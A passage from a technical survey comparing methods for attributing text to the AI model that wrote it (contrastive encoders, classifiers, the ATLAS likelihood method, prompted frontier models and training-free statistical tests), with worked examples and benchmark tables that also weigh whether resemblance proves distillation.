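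PhantomHunter can detect AI text well even when it mistakes the family, because its three detectors usually agree. For example, if they give a text AI probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the family weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the final score is 0.85. If the family classifier reverses the weights, the score is 0.75, so the text still counts as AI-written.

The experiment favours PhantomHunter because the three models that compute the probabilities are the ancestors of every tuned model in the test. An investigator would need to have the right ancestor among the models used. Shi and colleagues added a label for "others", but they trained and tested it on texts by the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it does not show that the method can reject an unknown family. They leave unknown families to future work and advise against disciplining a student based on PhantomHunter's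 output alone.

### A model trained on another model's outputs

Distillation makes a model's source ambiguous, because a student model can take its weights from one family and its style from a teacher in another. Ko and colleagues tested whether a student's texts reveal its teacher. They used ATLAS, a likelihood method rather than a contrastive encoder, but the question of what resemblance proves applies to both.

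They trained ATLAS on three candidate families only: GPT, Claude and Gemini. For each text, they computed the average log-probability per token under a language model adapted to family k, written s_k, and under the same model without any adaptation, written s_0. The score for family k is

z_k = ((s_k − s_0) − μ_k) / σ_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of s_k − s_0 over texts by Mistral and Llama, which serve as unrelated families. The text goes to the family with the highest z. Separately, a text counts as rejected if no family's model explains it better than the unadapted one, which means that s_k − s_0 is negative for all three.

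For example, a text's gains over the unadapted model might be 0.2 for GPT, 0.3 for Claude and 0.1 for Gemini. If the unrelated texts have average gains of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05, all with a standard deviation of 0.1, the z scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The method attributes the text to GPT, although Claude's model gives it the highest probability, because Claude's model also raises the probability of unrelated texts.

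Ko and colleagues applied this to six public models whose developers name the teacher model, recent commercial models, and two models with no reported distillation from the three families. Each row gives the percentage of a model's texts attributed to each candidate and the percentage rejected.

| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teacher known* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B, taught by GPT | 93.6 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
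| Llama-3.1-8B, taught by GPT | 87.3 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, taught by Claude | 5.8 | 92.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, taught by Claude | 23.0 | 76.4 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, taught by Gemini | 13.4 | 10.6 | 76.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, taught by Gemini | 30.6 | 6.1 | 63.3 | 1.5 |
| *Commercial models* | | | | |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
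| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 31.5 | 63.6 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *No reported distillation* | | | | |
| Falcon3-7B | 40.6 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 |
| Granite-3.0-8B | 37.7 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 74.6 |

For all six students, ATLAS most often attributed the texts to the true teacher. Guessing among three families would achieve this once in 729 tries, so the teacher's style survives distillation. The conditions were favourable, though, because at least four of the students learned from the exact version ATLAS had trained on, with little or no version shift. The test also could not show whether ATLAS would attribute the texts to the teacher or the base model, because the base models, Qwen and Llama, were not candidates.

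Ko and colleagues say only that the commercial models Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo most resemble Claude. They do not assume that the Chinese companies behind them, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled it. The table might seem to show distillation, since both models have shares as high as those of the known students and almost no rejected texts, whereas the two comparison models have rejection rates of about 70%.

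The rejection rates do not support that conclusion. If a low rate were a sign of distillation, the known students should have the lowest rates, but theirs reach 30.2%, while no commercial model in the table exceeds 0.4%. The rate more likely reflects how much a text resembles the polished prose of current leading models in general. Falcon3 and Granite 3.0 are small models from 2024, so they differ from Kimi-K2.6 in size and age as well as in their reported training. A fair comparison would need a large model from 2026 whose developer demonstrably used no other model's outputs, and the experiment does not include one.

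The shares don't prove distillation either. ATLAS must attribute every text to one of three families, so the shares always add up to 100%. Kimi-K2.6 may be closer to Claude than to the other two families but closer still to some fourth model. ATLAS also tends to attribute new models' texts to Claude, at least in its five-family version. That version attributed a third of the texts by later Gemini versions to Claude, which is hardly evidence that Google distilled Claude.

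The most common attribution for MiniMax changed from Claude to GPT between M2.7 Turbo and M3, and DeepSeek's attributions went from an even mixture to 90.6% GPT between successive versions. The companies may have changed teacher models, but a general drift in style would produce the same results.

Models could also resemble each other without deliberate distillation. Web pages now contain a lot of text by GPT and Claude, which any developer's crawler may collect. Developers also train on public datasets that other models wrote. La Cava and Tagarelli mention that NVIDIA used several open models to generate training data for its Nemotron family, so one model can learn partly from many others. Resemblance also doesn't show which of two models learned from the other, or whether both learned from a third source.

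A high share is stronger evidence of distillation if few undistilled models have one. Three of the six known students had a share of at least 85% for their teacher. If one in ten comparable undistilled models also reached 85%, such a share would raise an investigator's probability of distillation from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. If half of them did, the probability would stay at 50%. Two models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, are too small a sample, and too unlike the commercial models, to show which rate is closer to the truth.

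## Comparison with classifiers, likelihood methods and prompted language models

The accuracy of a contrastive method depends on its encoder, training objective and decision rule, so measuring what the objective adds requires changing it while keeping the encoder the same. Ko and colleagues did this on MAABench by training two contrastive methods and two ordinary classifiers on the same seven-billion-parameter encoder, with the same data and learning schedule. Other methods use no trained embedding and instead compare the probabilities that language models assign to a text, or prompt a language model to identify its author.

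### Classifiers on the same encoder

One of the two classifiers, the standard cross-entropy baseline, comes from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It is built on LLM2Vec, an encoder adapted from a language model.

Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chat assistants of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier built on LLM2Vec on 10,000 answers from each. It attributed 97.1% of new answers correctly, compared with 91.1% when BERT replaced LLM2Vec. Changing the encoder thus added six points, whereas Ai and colleagues had gained about one point on TuringBench by adding a contrastive term to BERT. Word choice provided most of the evidence. Accuracy was still 95.1% after removing punctuation and formatting, and 88.9% after also shuffling the words of every answer.

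An experiment by Sun, Yin and colleagues supports the view that attribution fails on OpenTuringBench's essays because the training texts lack variety. They trained the classifier on answers by four open models to one collection of prompts and tested it on answers to another. Accuracy was between 88.3% and 99.1% for every pair of collections. The four models (small versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) are also among the seven in OpenTuringBench, where classifiers of this design attributed at most 62% of the essays correctly. Both studies generated the training texts with almost no randomness, so low temperature is probably not the cause. The main difference is that Sun, Yin and colleagues used varied requests from chat users, while OpenTuringBench used only requests for news articles. However, the three extra models also make OpenTuringBench harder.

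The other classifier is DA-MTL, which Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Two Birds with One Stone*, designed for detection and attribution together. It has one encoder and two linear layers. The first estimates the probability that an AI wrote the text, and the second gives a probability for each source. Training minimises the two cross-entropy losses with equal weight:

L = 0.5 × L_detection + 0.5 × L_attribution

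Rao and colleagues noticed that a classifier learns to separate human text from ChatGPT's much faster than it learns to separate the text of two chatbots. They gave each distinction its own layer so that a single layer would not have to handle both. On nine English collections, this raised the F1 score over the same encoder with a single layer by an average of 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the encoder. The remaining errors were often between related models. For example, the method confused Alpaca with the OpenAI model whose outputs Alpaca's developers had used for training.

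Rao and colleagues also tested transfer between languages, which the contrastive studies have not done for attribution. When they trained on one language and tested on others, accuracy ranged from about 21% to 91%. The low end is close to guessing among the five models they used. Transfer worked well between related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Spanish and Catalan.

There is a mathematical reason to expect classifiers and contrastive methods to perform alike. Cross-entropy sets no target for the distance between two texts, but it does move each text's embedding in a definite direction. If w_k is the weight vector of source k, p_k the probability that the classifier gives it, and y the true source, the change in the embedding h that lowers the loss fastest is

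w_y − Σ p_k w_k

Suppose two sources have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a text by the first has the embedding (0.5, 0.5). The classifier gives each source a probability of 0.5, so the average of the weight vectors, weighted by probability, is also (0.5, 0.5). Training moves the embedding in the direction (1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −0.5), toward the first source's vector and away from the second's. Each weight vector works much like a learned centroid, and training moves all texts by a source toward its vector. A contrastive loss has a similar effect, but uses the embeddings of other texts in place of the weight vectors.

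The table gives accuracy on MAABench in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Same conditions | Domain shift | Version shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive (contrastive) | 99.51 | 94.69 | 70.60 | 63.32 |
| OTBDetector (contrastive) | 99.50 | 94.89 | 70.20 | 63.48 |
| DA-MTL (classifier) | 99.58 | 95.31 | 71.08 | 64.99 |
| Idiosyncrasies (classifier) | 99.56 | 95.04 | 71.98 | 65.27 |
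| ATLAS (likelihood) | 99.72 | 97.97 | 84.30 | 74.27 |

Both classifiers score higher than both contrastive methods in every column, but by less than two points. This lead could be chance, because OTBDetector's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs when domain and version both changed. The table rules out a substantial benefit from the contrastive objective, at least for these five families and this encoder. All four methods lose about 28 to 29 points when the versions change, so the choice between classifier and contrastive training has little effect on that drop.

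The four methods also differ less than one would expect from their names. MAABench's attribution task has no human texts, so Ko and colleagues switched off DA-MTL's detection layer. This left a linear layer with cross-entropy, the same design as Idiosyncrasies. Ko and colleagues' version of DeTeCtive has a single contrastive level and a cross-entropy term.

Since DA-MTL and Idiosyncrasies are nearly the same classifier in this setting, any gap between their scores reflects chance and small differences in implementation. The gap is under one point on MAABench. On OpenTuringBench, where Ko and colleagues report one run per method, it is about 10 points on ordinary news articles (99.87% attributed correctly by DA-MTL and 89.90% by Idiosyncrasies) and 21 points on essays (62.19% and 41.11%). The Idiosyncrasies run probably went wrong in training. The contrastive methods' essay scores lie between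 those of the two classifiers, so the essay test can't show which objective transfers better.

The classifiers have a clearer lead in detection. In a test where both the domains and the model versions were new, with thresholds set to catch 95% of AI texts, DeTeCtive wrongly flagged 7.29% of human texts and OTBDetector 10.41%. The classifiers Idiosyncrasies and DA-MTL wrongly flagged 0.28% and 0%.

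### One language model per family

ATLAS, Ko and colleagues' own method, learns what each family's writing is like without comparing it with other families' writing. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model whose weights W stay fixed. For each family k, it trains a vector that goes in front of the text and a small correction to the weights:

W_k = W + B_k A

All families share the matrix A, and each family has its own B_k. Training on a text by GPT updates A and the GPT-specific parts, only to make that text more probable. The trainable parts total 24.8 million parameters, or 0.33% of the model.

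To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through all five adapted models and records the log-probability ℓ_{k,t} that family k's model gives to token t. The obvious next step is to average these for each family and pick the highest average. A few very improbable tokens can dominate an average of logarithms, however, so ATLAS scores each token separately:

r_{k,t} = exp( −(1/T) Σ_j max(ℓ_{j,t} − ℓ_{k,t}, 0) )

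The sum runs over the other families j, and T is a constant that softens the comparison. The score is 1 if family k gives the token the highest probability, and it falls toward 0 as other families give the token higher probabilities than k does. No token can contribute more than 1, however extreme its probability. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, then picks the family with the highest average.

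For example, suppose family A gives nine tokens of a ten-token text a probability of 0.2 and the last one 0.0001, perhaps because it is an unusual name. Family B gives the nine tokens 0.1 and the last one 0.2. The average log-probability is −2.37 for A and −2.23 for B, so this measure would attribute the text to B because of a single token. With T = 1, A scores 1 on nine tokens and 0.0005 on the last, an average of 0.90. B scores 0.5 on nine tokens and 1 on the last, an average of 0.55. ATLAS therefore attributes the text to A, which gave nine of the ten tokens a higher probability.

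On new model versions, ATLAS had 84.30% accuracy, against 71.98% for the best classifier. When the domain changed as well, its accuracy was 74.27%, nine points ahead. On OpenTuringBench's essays, it reached 95.71%, more than 33 points above the next best method.

Clipping accounts for only part of this gain. In a test with 10,000 training texts per family, Ko and colleagues removed clipping and used the plain average log-probability. Accuracy on new versions fell from 82.79% to 78.24%, still nine points above the best encoder-based method with the same amount of data. When both domain and version were new, accuracy fell from 72.07% to 66.95%, only three points above the best of the other methods. Modelling the text therefore accounts for most of the gain on new versions, but clipping accounts for most of it when the domain is also new.

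Ko and colleagues attribute the gain to shortcut learning in the other methods. A classifier or contrastive encoder can reach a very low loss by using a few strong differences between the training versions, so training then does little to teach it weaker ones. A language model is trained to predict every token, so it also learns writing habits that barely help distinguish GPT-5 from Claude Opus 4.6 but may persist in later GPT versions. The explanation fits the results, and earlier work on generative classifiers supports it, but Ko and colleagues did not identify the habits involved. ATLAS still misattributes about one in six texts from a new version, so it also relies on some version-specific features.

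The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each text passes through the seven-billion-parameter backbone once for every source, so MAABench requires five passes and a list of twenty sources requires twenty. An encoder needs one pass regardless of the number of sources. A smaller backbone closes most of this gap in computation. With 1.5 billion parameters, ATLAS reached 96.17% accuracy on new domains, 81.00% on new versions and 70.28% when both were new, more than any of the four encoder-based methods. Five passes through that backbone take about as much computation as one pass through the larger encoder those methods used. With half a billion parameters, its accuracy on new domains fell to 88.19%, well below the other methods, though it stayed ahead on new versions.

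All these figures come from the team that built both ATLAS and MAABench, and nobody outside the team has yet published a comparison. The team also chose the settings for the competing methods, and the weak Idiosyncrasies run on OpenTuringBench suggests that they did not tune every competitor with equal care. The lead on new versions is too large and too steady to come from random variation in training, since ATLAS varied by only 0.08 points between runs and the others by at most 1.3. On the essays, the low scores of the contrastive methods agree with La Cava and Tagarelli's original results, but ATLAS's 95.71% comes from a single run.

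### Asking a frontier model

A user can ask a language model which model wrote a text without first training it on labelled texts. The prompted model relies on whatever it learned about other models' writing during its own training, from web data that already contained much AI text.

In 2025, prompting language models to identify which model wrote a text did not look promising. *Know Thyself? On the Incapability and Implications of AI Self-Recognition* (2025) collected 100 texts from each of ten models and asked all ten to pick each text's author from the list. It concluded that the models could not reliably recognize their own writing.

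About a year later, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, got very different results. They generated texts with 34 models from 11 laboratories, released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles on events of October 2026 and 25 opinion pieces, about 2,550 texts in all. They then gave five frontier models one text at a time, without web access, example texts or a list of candidates. They asked for the developer, model family and exact version, with quoted evidence and a confidence level.

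The table gives the percentage of texts for which each prompted model named the right laboratory and the percentage for which it named the exact model.

| Prompted model | Laboratory, texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Laboratory, texts by the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
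| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Prompted models had trouble naming the exact model that wrote a text, and their success depended on how long that model had been public. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 was right for 64% of the texts by the three older models, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. The usual mistake was to name an older model from the same laboratory. Text labeled with a new model's name takes time to spread across the web, and a prompted model can learn to associate the two only if such text reached its training data.

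A model can recognise a laboratory's style without this delay. Opus 5.5 recognised the laboratory behind two models released after it, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. This is the same kind of problem as MAABench's version shift, on which the trained encoders scored about 70%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the texts, prompts and candidates all differ. The encoders had also seen only one version of each family, while a frontier model has probably read text by many versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. It would be worth training an encoder on as many versions to see how much of the difference disappears.

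The 98% is the share of texts by the three large laboratories that Opus 5.5 attributed correctly. It leaves out texts by other laboratories that Opus 5.5 wrongly attributed to one of the three, so it also doesn't show how far to trust an answer of "Anthropic". The scores imply that about 13 of the 34 models came from the three. If all the misattributed texts from the other 21 models were attributed to the three, only about 43% of the answers naming Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would be right in this collection. The true figure must be higher, since some errors name another small laboratory, but Desai and colleagues report that the three best prompted models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude.

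Desai and colleagues consider two reasons for such errors. The prompted model may lack information about the new model and default to a familiar name, or the new model may write like Claude because its developer trained it on Claude's outputs. They favour the first reason for most open models, since the explanations cite few of Claude's distinctive traits. They favour the second for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, because the explanations mention the dry wit seen in Claude's texts and a separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift.

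Fable 5.2 attributed 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot. ATLAS, which had to choose among three families, had attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude.

The quoted evidence is an advantage over an embedding, which gives only a distance. According to the explanations, GPT hedges its claims and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. Some of these signs are easily lost, since a word processor can change every quotation mark in a document. Desai and colleagues did not test attribution between laboratories after such a change. An explanation may also differ from the real reason for the answer.

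### Statistical tests without training

The accuracy of the methods described so far has been measured on particular collections, with no guarantee for any other text. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) present a test that has a proved error rate but requires access to the suspected model.

Suppose the question is whether model A wrote a text of N tokens. The test first computes the log-perplexity, the average surprise of A at the tokens in the text:

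L_A = −(1/N) Σ log p_A(token t | earlier tokens)

It then computes the average entropy of A's predictions at the same positions, which is the log-perplexity expected if A wrote the text. If A did write it, the two numbers should be close. If another source wrote it, log-perplexity instead approaches the average cross-entropy between that source and A. The test attributes the text to A if the gap between log-perplexity and entropy is below a tolerance that the user sets.

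For example, in a language with only two words, model A writes "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, so its entropy is 0.50. Source B writes each word half the time, and the average surprisal of B's texts under A is 0.92. The midpoint of these two values is 0.71. A 25-word text by A has an average surprisal above 0.71 only if at least nine of its words are "no", which happens about 5% of the time. A 100-word text needs at least 36, which happens about once in 7,000 texts.

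Real models choose each token based on all earlier ones, so the standard results for independent draws do not apply. Radvand and colleagues wrote the gap as an average of martingale differences, which are random terms whose expected value is zero given everything that came before. Known inequalities for such averages then show that the probabilities of missing a text by A and of wrongly attributing one to A both fall exponentially with length. Roughly, if the bound on the error is 1% at 200 tokens, it is 0.01% at 400.

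They also proved that for some pairs of models, no test's error rate can fall faster than exponentially with text length. For example, if B gives every possible next token at least half the probability that A gives it, then any text of N tokens is at least 2^−N times as probable under B as under A. A test that attributes 99% of A's texts to A must therefore also attribute B's texts to A with a probability of at least 0.99 × 2^−N. This limit applies to every method that uses only the text, including embedding-based methods.

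How fast the exponential decline is depends on how much the two sources differ. Two sizes of one model assign nearly the same probabilities, so the exponent may be so small that an ordinary essay is too short to tell them apart. The guarantee also covers only sources that A's surprise can distinguish. If A in the example had written "yes" and "no" equally often, its surprise would have been the same for every text, and the test could not have distinguished A from any other source.

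The test also requires access to the model's token probabilities. Open models provide all of them, and some commercial services return them too, but Anthropic's does not. When they are unavailable, the user has to estimate them by repeatedly sampling the next token after the same preceding text. In Radvand and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 samples nearly matched the exact probabilities in most settings. At 1,000 samples per position, a 300-token text would require 300,000 samples. An investigator also rarely knows the prompt, and without it the computed probabilities differ from those the model used.

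In return, the test can answer "not A" when the true source is unknown, which a closed-set classifier can't do. It works less well with a stand-in for the suspected model. On MAABench, Ko and colleagues tried five methods that compute similar statistics with freely available models and feed the results to a small classifier. The best, Sniffer, attributed 76.00% of texts correctly under training conditions and 51.97% on new versions, far below the trained encoders.

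### Model families in a detector's embeddings

If classifiers match contrastive methods, information about which model wrote a text might not depend on attribution training at all. Pangram Labs found evidence of this when it examined the AI detector it sells. The detector is a language model fine-tuned to distinguish human, AI-assisted and AI-written text, without labels for the source model.

Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026), in *Seeing in Pangram Space*, recorded the detector's 5,120-number internal vectors at every second layer. Maps of these vectors showed clusters by model family, so they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the fixed vectors as input. They used 500 texts from each of six families (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), with 80% for training and the rest for testing. At the best layer, the probe identified the right family 91% of the time,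 compared with 17% for guessing.

The test texts came from the same domains and model versions as the probe's training texts, so the 91% corresponds to the "same conditions" column on MAABench, where the trained methods score above 99%. It does not measure performance on new model versions. Choosing the best of about 20 layers on only 600 test texts also inflates the figure slightly.

The result varies across versions of the product. In Pangram 3.1 and 3.3.2, the probe's accuracy stayed high through the later layers, but in version 3.2 it declined after layer 12. Version 3.2 was nevertheless better than 3.1 at telling human from AI text, so a detector can discard the differences between families without losing accuracy at its own task. Training an encoder for attribution, with either cross-entropy or a contrastive loss, makes it keep those differences reliably.

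### Where embeddings keep an advantage

Embeddings still scale best to long lists of sources or large numbers of texts. The encoder reads each text once, and comparing the result with a thousand centroids takes almost no extra time, whereas ATLAS would need a thousand passes over the text. Commercial models charge for every text, and Desai and colleagues could not afford to run Fable 5.2 on their full collection of 36,000 documents for the detection task. An encoder also runs on the user's own machine, which matters to a university with confidential student essays.

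Trained encoders also seem to have an advantage on small and obscure models. Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for only about a third of the texts from outside the three largest laboratories, while OTBDetector and DeTeCtive correctly attributed more than 99% of the news articles by OpenTuringBench's seven open models. Anyone who can run a model can generate labelled texts with it on the day of its release, and an encoder can then learn to recognise that exact version before much of its writing is on the web. A privately tuned model's writing may never appear in a frontier model's training data.

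With stored embeddings, a user can also add a source without training, though with the loss of accuracy that comes with plain averages. Adding one to ATLAS would require training a new B_k. But a classifier's encoder also produces embeddings that a user could store. Nobody has published a fair test of the contrastive objective, which would involve training both kinds of encoder on the same sources, adding a new source to each reference set and comparing the results.

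The most distinctive use of an embedding is to compare texts when no candidate source is known. A platform that receives 500 suspicious product reviews may want to know whether one model wrote them all before trying to identify it. ATLAS and the classifiers give scores only for the model families on their lists, and Radvand and colleagues' test requires a suspected model. An encoder gives a similarity for every pair of reviews, and the few-shot experiments with style representations found that averaging several texts makes the signal much stronger. No one has yet measured how well a contrastive encoder groups texts written by several unfamiliar models.
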